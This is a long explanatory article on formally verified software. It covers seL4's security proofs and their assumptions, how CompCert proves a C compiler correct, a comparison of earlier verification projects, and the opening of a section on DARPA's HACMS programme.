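Before the C verification began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had turned up 16 defects in the C code. The verification then found another 144. These counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because nobody had tested the code thoroughly. Many of the defects could have crashed the kernel or created security holes. Most were simple mistakes such as typos. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, and most of the code handled this correctly, but one place checked for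 zero instead.

The count of 160 also leaves out design errors. During the first refinement step, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes fixed errors in the algorithms or design, such as a missing check on input from a user program. The other half only made the proof easier. The design was sound by the time the team verified the C code, and none of the bugs found at that stage came from a flawed algorithm.

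Verifying a change to the kernel could take a lot of work. When the developers added a call that combined several existing ones, they updated the proof in less than a week. But they also added a new kind of capability that the kernel creates while delivering a message and deletes after one use. This broke many invariants about how capabilities are created and deleted. The change affected less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to verify.

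### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows something it shouldn't. The team therefore also proved security properties of the abstract specification. The refinement proof extended these results to the C code, so the team didn't have to reason about pointers again. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2014 that working on the specification instead of the code cut the effort by at least a factor of ten.

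In 2011 the team proved an integrity theorem, which shows that a program can't change data unless its capabilities authorise it to. If a mail program has no authority over a file server's memory, no sequence of kernel calls will let it write there. The team also proved that programs can't gain authority that nobody explicitly gave them.

Integrity also limits which memory a program can read directly, but RISC-V International points out that this is not enough to stop secrets leaking. For example, the "no such file" message in the first section leaked information without letting anyone read a file. Confidentiality requires a stronger property called noninterference, which means that nothing one program does may change what another can observe unless the security policy allows information to flow from the first to the second.

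Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread. A kernel that picked T1 when a secret bit was 0 and T2 when it was 1 would satisfy that specification, but anyone who saw which thread ran would learn the bit. A confidentiality proof therefore has to deal with every choice the specification leaves open. The theorem for seL4 applies only between security domains, which are groups of threads that take turns on a schedule fixed in advance.

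The confidentiality proof was complete in 2013. Slides from NICTA (2013) describe it as the first such theorem for the code of a general-purpose kernel. According to the slides, the theorem applied only if devices could not deliver interrupts or write directly to memory, and it did not cover information leaked through timing.

Integrity and confidentiality together imply most of availability, the property that one program can't deprive another of resources. They don't guarantee that the kernel responds in time. That required a separate analysis, which fell out of use around 2017, according to *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026).

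None of these theorems helps if someone sets the system up badly, for example by giving two supposedly isolated programs write access to the same memory. The team therefore built a language for describing which capabilities each program should start with, and an initialiser that sets up the system to match that description at startup. The team also proved the initialiser correct.

### From C to machine code

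The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, so the compiled kernel could still have been faulty if the compiler had a bug or gave a piece of C a different meaning from the one the team had assumed.

The team first tried compiling the verified kernel with CompCert, the verified compiler, but the kernel crashed because the instructions for linking the compiled pieces together relied on behavior specific to GCC, the usual compiler. That was easy to fix. The bigger problem was that kernel code deliberately breaks the official C standard in a few places, for instance by treating whole numbers as memory addresses. CompCert's guarantee, as the team understood it, covered only code that followed the standard.

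The team then turned to translation validation, which means checking the output of one particular run of a tool, in place of proving the tool correct for all runs. It compiled seL4 with GCC and checked the result one function at a time:

1. A tool used a detailed model of Arm processors, written in HOL4, to work out what each function's machine code does and express it in logic.
2. Other tools converted this description and the C function's meaning into the same simple language of flow graphs.
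3. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and Sonolar, tried to prove that the machine code did only what the C function allowed.

By 2014 this check succeeded for all the C functions in the original verification when GCC used a modest level of optimisation, leaving aside a few that control the hardware directly. At the level the kernel normally used, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. The lower level typically made kernel calls 15 to 25% slower.

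The result removes GCC from the trusted computing base but adds the solvers and the checking tool. Unlike the rest of the proof, this part is not checked entirely by a logical kernel like Isabelle's. A solver bug could in principle hide a mismatch, but only if GCC had also miscompiled seL4.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, publishes a list of the proof assumptions, the things that a proof takes for granted and so does not protect against. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs hold only if:

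- The hand-written assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it for Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including the one that stores recent translations of memory addresses.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel correctly and leaves it in a consistent starting state.
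- The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent while it runs. The team proved the conditions that it thought necessary for this, but Isabelle did not check that the list of conditions was complete.
- No device overwrites the kernel. Many disk and network controllers can write to memory without going through the processor, so their drivers need verifying too.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The Foundation says openly that this one is false, because the model leaves out timing.

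The proofs also depend on Isabelle's logic and on Isabelle checking them correctly. The Foundation advises anyone worried about the proofs to worry first about the hardware and the unverified code, which are much more likely to cause trouble.

Experience seems to support this. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The Foundation is reporting on its own kernel, but it also admits to small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code and the parts that deal directly with hardware. In 2026 it audited such code for version 17.0.0 and fixed a number of problems, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

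### Where the proofs stand in 2026

A proof about seL4 on one type of processor does not automatically apply to another, because the hardware model and some of the code differ. The table shows the status of the proofs in early October 2026. "MCS" is a variant of seL4 for real-time systems.

| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
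| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, completed in 2026 | Not proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proof announced in 2021 |
| 64-bit Intel | Proved, without the fast path | Not proved | Not proved |
| MCS on 64-bit RISC-V | Proved in 2026 | Not proved | Not proved |
| MCS on 64-bit Arm | In progress | Not proved | Not proved |

Each row refers to a particular configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only the functional correctness proof for the 32-bit Arm version that can host other operating systems. Versions that run on several processor cores are unverified. The same list does not mention machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, although Gernot Heiser (2021) announced that the proof there reached the executable code.

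The results for 64-bit Arm (AArch64) matter because so many current devices use these processors. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, had already proved functional correctness and integrity for this version. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that Proofcraft has now added confidentiality. On 64-bit Arm, seL4 supports virtual processors, which can run a whole guest operating system, and separate floating-point calculations for each thread. Barry (2026) explains that both leave data in the processor's registers that may remain when the kernel switches to another program. This is the read_file buffer problem in hardware, and Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to handle it.

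MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, which run vital and less important software on the same processor. A car's computer might control the brakes and also play music. In the MCS variant, programs need capabilities for processor time as well as for memory and messages, so the music player can't take time that the brakes need. Adding capabilities for time required changes throughout the kernel, and the proof that the C code matches the design had to cover about 500 functions.

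The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) announced that MCS on 64-bit RISC-V had a functional correctness proof. Work on the MCS proofs also uncovered some of the problems that this release fixed. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm under DARPA's PROVERS programme, and the Foundation plans to make MCS the standard version of seL4 once it is verified.

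## How did CompCert prove a compiler correct?

Xavier Leroy's group at Inria, the French computer science institute, set out to prove that a compiler would never introduce a bug into any program, whereas the seL4 team checked what GCC produced for one program. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, which Leroy published in July 2009 after about five years' work, presented the resulting compiler, CompCert. It translates a large part of the C language into assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions.

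### Miscompilation

Miscompilation happens when a compiler silently turns correct source code into wrong instructions. Suppose someone has proved that the C code for read_file, which tests who owns a file before returning it, never returns another user's file. Compilers speed up programs by removing tests whose results they can predict. If the compiler wrongly predicts that the ownership test always succeeds, it will delete the test. The proof about the C code is still valid, but the compiled program lets users read each other's files, and nothing in the source code shows why.

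CompCert's *Context and motivations* page cites evidence that compilers do make such mistakes. In 1995, a commercial test suite found integer division faults in 12 of 20 compilers. About a decade later, Eide and Regehr tested 13 compilers on "volatile" variables, which programs use to communicate with hardware, and found that all of them generated wrong code.

Compiler bugs matter little for ordinary software, which has many more bugs of its own, but makers of safety-critical software take them more seriously. Some turn off all the compiler's optimisations, the changes that make a program faster, and have engineers read through the assembly code. This is expensive and slows the software down, and the engineers can still miss errors.

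People had proved compilers correct before CompCert. The first proof, in 1967, covered the translation of arithmetic expressions for a very simple machine, and in 1972 researchers checked it with Stanford LCF, Milner's first proof checker. Later work mostly dealt with toy languages or single parts of a compiler. CompCert's proof covers the whole translation from C to assembly code.

### The semantic preservation theorem

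The meaning that CompCert preserves is a program's observable behaviour, which consists of its inputs and outputs in order and whether it finishes, runs forever or fails with an error. An error here means undefined behaviour, an operation for which the language defines no result, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array.

Let S be a source program and C the assembly code that the compiler produces from it. The theorem is:

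```
If    the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error,
and   S has no undefined behaviour,
then  every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S.
```

The first condition lets the compiler refuse a program. For example, CompCert refuses a program if a function has more than four gigabytes of local variables. Leroy points out that a compiler could satisfy the theorem by refusing every program. Only testing can show whether a compiler accepts the programs people want to compile.

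The last line doesn't require the compiled program C to have every behaviour of the source program S. In *CompCert* (2016), Leroy, Blazy and colleagues give the example of a program that adds f() and g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". The C language lets a compiler call the two functions in either order, so the source program may print "fg" or "gf". CompCert always calls g first, so the compiled program can print only "gf". This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof, but here the source program is the abstract system and the assembly code is the detailed one.

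Any property proved about the observable behaviour of a C program therefore still holds after compilation, without any further proof about the compiler. CompCert does not count running time or memory use as observable, so a compiled program may leak a secret through its timing, or run out of memory, without violating the theorem.

### Deleting a division by zero

The condition about undefined behaviour may look like a loophole, but without it the compiler could not do some very ordinary optimisations. Consider this fragment, where n comes from the user:

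```
print("hello")
x = 100 / n        (nothing ever reads x)
```

A compiler can make this program faster by deleting the second line, because the result of the division is never used. But if n is 0, the original program fails at that line and the shortened one doesn't. A theorem that required identical behaviour in every case would force the compiler to keep the division unless it could prove that n is never 0.

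CompCert's theorem allows the deletion. If n can never be 0, removing the division has no observable effect. If n can be 0, the source program has undefined behaviour, so the theorem does not apply to it.

CompCert's developers have since proved a slightly stronger theorem that also covers programs with errors. It allows the compiled program to "improve on" the source program by replacing undefined behaviour with something better defined. *Compiling avionics software with a formally verified compiler* (Blazy, 2014) describes a program that prints a message and then divides 1 by 0 without using the result. CompCert deletes the division, so the compiled program prints the same message and finishes normally.

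Some of what the theorem permits as an "improvement" can be harmful. Leroy and colleagues also describe a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. CompCert adds no check for this. The write might land in unused memory and do no harm, or it might overwrite the address that the function should return to, after which the program could do almost anything. Attackers exploit mistakes of this kind, and a verified compiler doesn't stop them. To get the full benefit of CompCert, a programmer first has to show that the source code has no undefined behaviour, for example with an automatic code analysis tool.

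CompCert does make this a little easier by defining some operations that the C standard leaves undefined. For instance, if the sum of two signed numbers is too large to fit, the standard permits any result, but CompCert's version of C specifies one.

### From C to assembly in small steps

CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each of which either rewrites it in a simpler language or makes it faster. According to the current CompCert manual, there are 15 verified passes, with eight languages between C and assembly:

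| Language | What the compiler has done to reach it |
|---|---|
| Clight | Moved assignments and function calls out of expressions, which fixes the order of evaluation |
| C#minor | Replaced operations that depend on types, such as "+", with specific ones for whole numbers, fractions or pointers |
| Cminor | Decided which local variables need a place in memory |
| CminorSel | Chosen operations that the processor offers |
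| RTL | Broken the program into simple instructions that use as many temporary variables as they like |
| LTL | Given each temporary variable a processor register or a place in memory |
| Linear | Arranged the instructions in a list, with jumps between them |
| Mach | Fixed the layout of each function's data in memory |

The last pass turns Mach into assembly code. Most of the optimisations take RTL as input and produce RTL as output, so there are more passes than languages.

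Leroy describes the compiling techniques as textbook material from the early 1990s. The number of languages is more unusual. Many small compilation steps were easier to prove correct than a few large ones, and each variation was easier to treat as a separate language. Every language therefore needed a formal semantics, an exact mathematical account of what each instruction does. In 2009 these semantics took 300 to 600 lines for each intermediate language and 1,100 for Clight, then the source language.

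### Proving constant propagation

Constant propagation is a pass that finds calculations whose result the compiler can work out in advance. Here is a version of read_file in something like RTL. It reads at most 4 × 1,024 bytes of a file:

```
1.  allowed = 0
2.  if owner = user, go to 3, otherwise go to 4
3.  allowed = 1
4.  k = 4
5.  size = k × 1024
6.  if allowed = 1, go to 7, otherwise go to 8
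7.  return the first "size" bytes of the file
8.  return "refused"
```

The pass first analyses the program. For every line, it records what it knows about each variable just before that line runs:

| Before line | allowed | k | size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | 0 | unknown | unknown |
| 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 5 | unknown | 4 | unknown |
| 6 | unknown | 4 | 4096 |

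The program can reach line 4 from line 2, with allowed = 0, or from line 3, with allowed = 1. An entry in the table has to be right for every route to its line, so the analysis must list allowed as "unknown" at line 4.

The pass then replaces line 5 with "size = 4096" and leaves line 6 unchanged, because it can't determine the result of that test.

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, proves the pass correct with a simulation. The proof pairs a state of the original program with a state of the new one if both are at the same line, with the same memory and the same values in their variables, and if those values agree with the table. It then has to establish this:

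```
If   s and t are paired, and the original program can step from s to s′,
then the new program can step from t to some t′, with the same input
     or output, such that s′ and t′ are paired.
```

At line 5, the original program multiplies k by 1,024. Because the two states are paired, k agrees with the table and must be 4, so the result is 4,096. The new program just stores 4,096. Both programs are now at line 6 with the same values, and size agrees with the table, so the new states are paired too. Most other lines are easier, because the pass hasn't changed them and the proof only has to show that the table is still right afterwards. The two programs also start in paired states, so they match at every step of every run. The full proof has to deal with every kind of instruction, and Leroy calls it large but straightforward.

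Suppose the analysis has a bug and covers only the route through line 3. It would record allowed = 1 before lines 4, 5 and 6. The pass would then treat the test on line 6 as always succeeding and replace it with a jump to line 7, so read_file would give any file to anybody. The proof fails with this bug because, when the owner and the user differ, the program goes from line 2 to line 4 with allowed = 0. This contradicts the table, so the new states are not paired.

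The analysis doesn't have to be precise to be correct, because an entry of "unknown" is always safe. If the analysis fails to finish, CompCert puts "unknown" everywhere and leaves the code unchanged. The proof guarantees only that the new program behaves like the old one, not that it is faster.

### Joining the proofs together

In most passes, the steps of the original program and the new one don't match one for one. If a pass deletes an instruction that does nothing, the original program takes a step while the new one takes none. A proof that always allowed this would accept a faulty compiler, because the original program might run forever without any input or output while the new one stayed stuck at a single point. Leroy's solution is to attach a measure, such as a non-negative whole number, to each state of the original program. The measure must go down whenever the original takes a step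 and the new program doesn't. It can't go down forever, so if the original keeps running, the new program must eventually take a step.

These simulations show that the compiled program can match the steps of the source program. Leroy calls this a forward simulation, although the forward simulation in the seL4 proof goes in the opposite direction, starting from the steps of the detailed system. Starting from the source is usually easier, but the theorem is about every behaviour of the compiled program. To prove the theorem from the simulation, Leroy uses the fact that assembly code is deterministic, meaning that with the same inputs it can behave in only one way. The simulation shows that the assembly code has some behaviour of the source program, and because assembly code is deterministic, it has no other behaviour.

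If two passes each satisfy the theorem, so does the compiler that joins them. Suppose the first pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the second turns I into C. If S has no undefined behaviour, neither does I, because all of I's behaviours are behaviours of S. The theorem for the second pass therefore applies to I, so every behaviour of C is a behaviour of I and hence of S. If either pass reports an error, so does the whole compiler. The same argument works for 15 passes, and a developer can change one pass without redoing the proofs for the others, as long as the languages stay the same.

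### Checking an answer instead of proving the method

For register allocation, the pass that produces LTL, CompCert relies partly on code that its proof does not cover. A processor has only a few registers, the storage places it can reach fastest, while an RTL program may have thousands of temporary variables. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at once. For example:

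```
1.  a = input
2.  b = a + 1
3.  c = b × 2
4.  return a + c
```

The program needs `a` until line 4, so `a` can't share a register with `b` or `c`. Nothing reads `b` after line 3, so `c` can reuse `b`'s register.

The compiler draws a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two that conflict. It must then give each point a colour, which stands for a register or a place in memory, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding the best colouring is very hard in general, so compilers use elaborate shortcuts that usually give a good answer. In 2009 Leroy considered the shortcut he had chosen difficult to prove correct directly, but checking its answer only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each line.

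So CompCert runs an unproved program to find the colouring, then a short checker that Leroy wrote and proved correct in Rocq. The checker tests three things:

- Variables that conflict have different places.
- No variable has a register that the program needs for something else at the time.
- Whole numbers and fractions are in registers of the right kind.

If the allocator put a and b in the same register, the first test would fail and CompCert would stop with an error. A bug in the allocator can therefore prevent a program from compiling, but it can't produce a wrong program.

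The proof still has to show that any answer passing these tests preserves the program's behaviour. It requires only that variables the program will read again have the right values. Other values can be lost, as b's is once c takes over its register. Leroy found that the usual textbook rules for drawing the graph were exactly what this proof needed.

This is translation validation, which the seL4 team also used on GCC's output. CompCert's guarantee is stronger because its checker is itself proved correct, while the seL4 team had to trust its checking tools. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler with a proved checker counts as a verified compiler if it reports an error whenever the check fails. When an optimisation's input and output are in the same language, the compiler can instead respond to a failed check by continuing with the unoptimised code. CompCert 2.0, released in June 2013, has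 a newer register allocator that relies on the same kind of check.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) point out in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that Rocq treats the allocator as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. The real allocator stores some information between calls, so its output might differ. A proof that relied on two calls returning the same output could therefore be wrong about the program that actually runs.

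### Effort and speed

In 2009 CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler made up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%. By 2016 the proof had grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years, still much less than the 22 person-years behind the first seL4 proof. One reason is that Leroy wrote nearly all of the compiler in Rocq's own programming language, so he could reason about it directly, whereas the seL4 team first had to build a formal model of C code. A tool then translates the Rocq code into OCaml to produce a runnable program. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) notes that Rocq checks the proof again each time someone builds CompCert from source.

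The 2009 version produced code only for PowerPC processors, which were common in aircraft. According to the project's release notes, CompCert added support for 32-bit Intel processors in September 2010, 64-bit Intel in February 2017, RISC-V in August 2017 and 64-bit Arm in September 2019. It supported 32-bit Arm by 2016.

The developers have compared the speed of compiled programs with GCC's several times. GCC has numbered levels of optimisation, where 0 means none:

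| Source | Processor | GCC version | Speed of CompCert's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leroy, 2009 | PowerPC | 4.0.1 | 7% slower than level 1, 12% slower than level 2 |
| Leroy and colleagues, 2016 | PowerPC and Arm | 4 | About 10% slower than level 1, 15% slower than level 2 and 20% slower than level 3 |
| Leroy and colleagues, 2016 | 32-bit Intel | 4 | About 20% slower than level 1 |
| Current manual | 64-bit Arm | 11 | About 90% of the speed at level 1 |

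The developers chose most of the test programs themselves, and Leroy warned in 2009 that his set was too small for firm conclusions. CompCert does worse on programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic, because it still lacks the loop optimisations they need. Switching ordinary software to CompCert means giving up some speed. But CompCert's code generally runs about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, so it is an improvement for companies that turn optimisation off because they don't trust it.

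### What the proof leaves out

In 2009, CompCert's proof covered the steps from a parsed, type-checked program to assembly code. It did not cover the parser, which works out the structure of the program's text, or the type checker. It also did not cover the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, or the linker, which combines the pieces of a program into one file that a computer can run.

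CompCert gained a verified parser in May 2014 and a verified type checker in June 2015. Unproved code works out the type of each expression and a proved pass checks the result, which is similar to how CompCert checks register allocation. Developers have also moved the handling of some C features from unproved code into proved code. For example, until November 2021, unproved code rewrote "bit fields", which pack several small values into one number, as ordinary arithmetic before the verified passes began.

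The preprocessor, which pastes files together and expands abbreviations before parsing, is still unproved. The assembler, the linker and some of the simplifications that follow parsing are also unproved. The project estimates that it has proved about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations. Even stating a theorem about the preprocessor would be hard, because nobody has written a mathematical specification of what it should do. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) notes that CompCert also uses unproved code to expand a few combined instructions, such as one that copies a block of memory.

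AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, has a tool called Valex that compares the finished executable with the assembly code. It checks that each function contains the right instructions and that every name refers to the same address throughout. This is translation validation again, but CompCert's manual still lists assembling and linking as having no formal guarantee.

The proof also depends on the formal descriptions of C and assembly being right. In 2009, Leroy called this perhaps the most delicate issue. If CompCert's description of an Arm instruction is wrong, the compiled program may misbehave even if the proof is flawless. Leroy's team has written an interpreter that runs C programs and has proved that it follows the formal description of C. People can use it to test whether CompCert's version of C matches what programmers expect.

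## Why did these proofs succeed when earlier ones had not?

The teams behind seL4 and CompCert had better proof assistants than the projects of the 1970s. They also chose targets much narrower than a whole operating system and worked for years with people who understood both the software and the proofs. Any of these advantages might explain their success. Several other projects had only some of them, so comparing the projects suggests which advantages mattered.

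### A complete proof with an older prover

A prover from the 1980s could verify a kernel down to its machine code, provided that the kernel was tiny. Bevier (1987) showed this in his doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, *A Verified Operating System Kernel*, with KIT ("kernel for isolated tasks"), which had about 300 machine instructions. KIT shared one processor among a fixed number of programs, passed one-word messages between them, and handled their errors and their input and output. It couldn't start a new program while running, and it had no files or shared memory.

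Bevier used the Boyer–Moore prover to prove that each program on KIT behaves as though it had a machine to itself and can communicate with the others only in the specified ways. Like the seL4 team later, he used refinement, with an intermediate description of the kernel. The proof took 1,020 definitions and 3,561 lemmas, which are smaller theorems used in the proof. It also exposed a bug that testing could easily have missed. If a device interrupted just after a program called the kernel, before the kernel had handled the call, the kernel lost the call.

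Bevier (1988) complains in *Kit* about how long he spent on basic facts about numbers, sets and lists because he lacked a good library. Nobody could deploy KIT, because its processor existed only as a definition in logic.

Bevier's colleagues at Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) in Austin used the same prover for what became known as the CLI stack. They verified a microprocessor design, FM8502, a translator from the assembly language Piton to FM8502 machine code, and a compiler from a small programming language, micro-Gypsy, to Piton. The compiler and the translator each produced code for the layer below, so the proofs could fit together. Bevier had written KIT for a different machine, so it had a place in the stack only in principle. The stack depended on a purpose-built processor, so its proofs were of little use to anyone with an ordinary computer.

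In his 2008 survey *Operating System Verification*, Gerwin Klein writes that more than a decade then passed without another serious attempt to verify operating system code on a larger scale. Klein was working on the seL4 proof at the time, so he was not a neutral judge of its rivals, but he gives most of them a good deal of credit.

### Small kernels that modern tools did not verify

VFiasco began in 2001 at universities in Dresden and Nijmegen. It used a modern prover, PVS, to try to verify Fiasco, a small working microkernel from the same family as seL4. But Fiasco was not designed for proof. It was written in C++, a large and untidy language, and it allowed interrupts almost everywhere, which the seL4 team avoided. The researchers produced a detailed model of C++ data types and a way to reason about a kernel's memory. Its successor, Robin, turned to another microkernel, Nova, and had completed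 about 70% of a high-level specification when it ended in April 2008. Neither project verified a significant part of its kernel's code.

The designers of Coyotos, another microkernel, tried to avoid the language problem by inventing BitC, a language meant to suit both kernels and proofs. They made progress on the language and the kernel, but the project ended early, without any published proofs about the kernel's code.

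Modern tools and a small kernel were therefore not enough. Both projects had fewer resources than seL4, so it is unclear whether the difficulty of C++ or the lack of people was the bigger problem.

### From logic gates to an email program

Verisoft, which started in 2003 with €14.8 million from the German government, had plenty of people. It aimed to prove, as a single theorem about a whole computer, that an email program worked correctly after compilation when running on a verified operating system and a processor verified down to its logic gates. The team also had to verify a compiler for C0 (a simpler language related to C) and a kernel that included a disk driver.

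By 2008 the public part of Verisoft had taken about 30 person-years. The team had built and specified every layer, and Isabelle had checked about 75% of the proofs. Some kernel calls and much of the operating system above the kernel remained to be verified, and the team had not published the final theorem. Trustworthy Systems puts the proof at about 245,000 steps. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe it in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* as similar in length to seL4's.

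Verisoft's compiler alone took 85,000 lines of proof for 1,500 lines of code. The proof was about twice as long as all of CompCert in 2009, although Verisoft's compiler did no optimising. It was this long partly because the team verified the compiler twice, first as a program in Isabelle's own language and then as a program in C0.

Klein doubted that many people would use the finished system. It ran only on Verisoft's own processor, VAMP, which existed in silicon but had few users. Wolfgang Paul, the project's scientific director, also said in 2008 that a hundredfold slowdown was acceptable if it made verification easier.

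Verisoft is the most useful comparison with seL4 because the two projects had so much in common. Both teams used Isabelle in the same years, and seL4's proof relied on a tool that Norbert Schirmer had built for Verisoft. The projects took similar amounts of work, about 30 person-years for Verisoft and about 22 for seL4. They differed mainly in what they tried to prove and how much they cared about speed. The seL4 team assumed that the processor and, at first, the compiler were correct, and spent its effort on one layer that would run fast on existing processors.

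### Why a wider target costs so much more

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, measured how the length of a proof depends on what it proves. They took 15,018 lemmas from the seL4 proofs and the two largest software verification projects in Isabelle's public archive. For each lemma, they compared the number of different definitions behind its statement with the number of lines in its proof. Within each project, proof length grew roughly with the square of the statement's size:

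```
lines of proof  ≈  c × (size of statement)²
```

The constant c varied widely from one project to another.

Invariants help explain the square. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 proofs. A kernel twice as large, with 20 of each, needs 400, and one ten times as large needs 10,000.

For seL4, the rule gives some daunting numbers. According to microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Gernot Heiser's blog, people wrote about 165,000 lines of the 2009 proof by hand, and the work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. Klein and colleagues found that effort grows in proportion to the length of a proof, so both figures should grow at the same rate:

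| Size of specification | Lines of proof | Person-years of proof work |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | 165,000 | 11 |
| Twice as large | 660,000 | 44 |
| Ten times as large | 16,500,000 | 1,100 |

If effort rose only in proportion to size, the last row would need 110 person-years. In seL4, the C code grew in line with the specification, so a specification ten times as large would mean fewer than 100,000 lines of C, which is still far smaller than a mainstream operating system.

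These numbers illustrate the rule but are not a reliable forecast. The researchers measured single lemmas, so applying the result to whole systems is an extrapolation. In most of the projects, the fit was also much weaker until they left out definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof never used, and it is hard to know which those are before writing the proof. A later study of about 200 articles in Isabelle's archive found a good fit in only about 50, though software verification was well represented among those.

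A target can also grow without any change to the code if the specification becomes more complete. The microkerneldude post gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. Proving that the output is in order is fairly easy, but a full specification must also say that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, which makes the proof longer.

Better tools reduce c, but the amount of proof may still grow with the square of the target's size. The post suggests, with many reservations, that automatic provers need about a fifth as much proof as interactive ones like Isabelle, for the simpler specifications they can handle. If the square rule also applied to automatic provers, which nobody has shown, a target 2.2 times as large would cancel that reduction, because 2.2² is about 5.

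### Dividing a kernel into layers

When proof size grows with the square of specification size, splitting a system into independent parts should reduce the total proof needed. If ten parts each have a tenth of the specification, each needs a hundredth of the proof, and together they need a tenth. Real parts are never fully independent, so someone also has to specify how they connect and prove that they work together.

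CertiKOS, a kernel that Yale researchers presented in 2016, follows this approach. The researchers built it in layers and verified each one using only the specification of the layers below. For example, one layer might store a queue of threads using pointers. After proving that the queue behaves like a simple list, they can verify the scheduler above it without reasoning about pointers. They also proved that the kernel works when several processor cores run it at once, which the seL4 proof does not cover. Each function has to meet its specification whatever the other cores are doing, as long as they follow the kernel's rules for sharing data.

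CertiKOS has 6,500 lines of C and assembly code, 1,400 lines of specification and 95,000 lines of proof in Rocq. The specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines by the same count. With seL4's constant c, the rule gives a CertiKOS proof of about 13,500 lines, and the actual proof is seven times as long. Concurrency probably explains part of the difference, and a line of Rocq is not equivalent to a line of Isabelle. Nobody has verified CertiKOS without layers, so we can't tell from these figures how much work the layers saved. CertiKOS runs on ordinary multi-core processors, but it seems to have remained mainly a research system.

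The microkerneldude post argues that layers would not have made seL4 much easier to verify. Designers of a microkernel move out every part that can work separately, so the remaining parts all depend on one another. The UCLA group also noticed in the 1970s, from its invariants, how closely its own kernel's data structures were linked.

### Systems builders and proof experts

Klein attributes much of seL4's success to how closely the kernel's design and verification teams worked together. The verifiers could object to a feature while it was still easy to change, and the designers could refuse simplifications that would slow the kernel. He contrasts this with Verisoft, which gave up speed to make its proofs easier, and with PSOS, whose design grew very complex. Researchers at NICTA also found a way for several people to work on one proof largely independently, which they used for 100,000 lines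 of the seL4 proof.

CompCert shows that a project doesn't need two teams, since Xavier Leroy was an expert in both fields and had already written compilers for the programming language OCaml. Bevier's thesis shows that one person can finish a proof, though he didn't try to build a kernel that people would use. Systems-building skills may therefore matter less for finishing a proof than for making the result useful.

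### What the comparison supports

The table sets out the projects that began before 2009:

| Project | Proof tools | Target | Person-years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Secure Unix | 1970s | Small kernel | 5 | 20% of proofs, slow kernel |
| KIT | 1980s | Tiny kernel | One doctorate | Complete, for an imaginary processor |
| VFiasco and Robin | 2000s | Small kernels in C++ | Smaller projects | No significant code proofs |
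| Verisoft | 2000s | Whole computer | About 30 | 75% of proofs by 2008, few likely users |
| CompCert | 2000s | Compiler | 3 by 2009 | Complete and in use |
| seL4 | 2000s | Small kernel | 22 | Complete and in use |

Better tools look necessary for software of a useful size, because nobody completed such a proof without them. UCLA chose much the same target and method as seL4, but its researchers found the code proofs so tedious that they advised others to wait for better tools. However, seL4 also had more than four times UCLA's effort, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools alone helped. The case for a narrow target is stronger, since Verisoft had the same tools as seL4 and more labour but had not finished when its funding ended.

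This is weak evidence by scientific standards, because there are only six rows and they are not independent: seL4 borrowed from Verisoft and learned from VFiasco. Better tools, narrower targets, larger and more skilled teams, and faster microkernels also arrived at about the same time. The UCLA group blamed its kernel's poor speed on a compiler that didn't optimise and on the cost of switching between programs, not on verification. By the time the seL4 project began, other researchers had shown that a microkernel could be fast, so people might now want to run a small kernel.

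## What did DARPA's HACMS programme show with drones and a helicopter?

seL4 and CompCert are each one part of a working system, and a typical car alone contains between 30 and 100 small computers. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from August 2012 to April 2017, tested whether a few verified parts could protect a whole vehicle from hackers. According to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. All three managed the programme, so they had an interest in its success.

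In 2015, two researchers took remote control of a Jeep that a reporter was driving on a highway and disabled its transmission. The demonstration led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

### Builders, toolmakers and attackers

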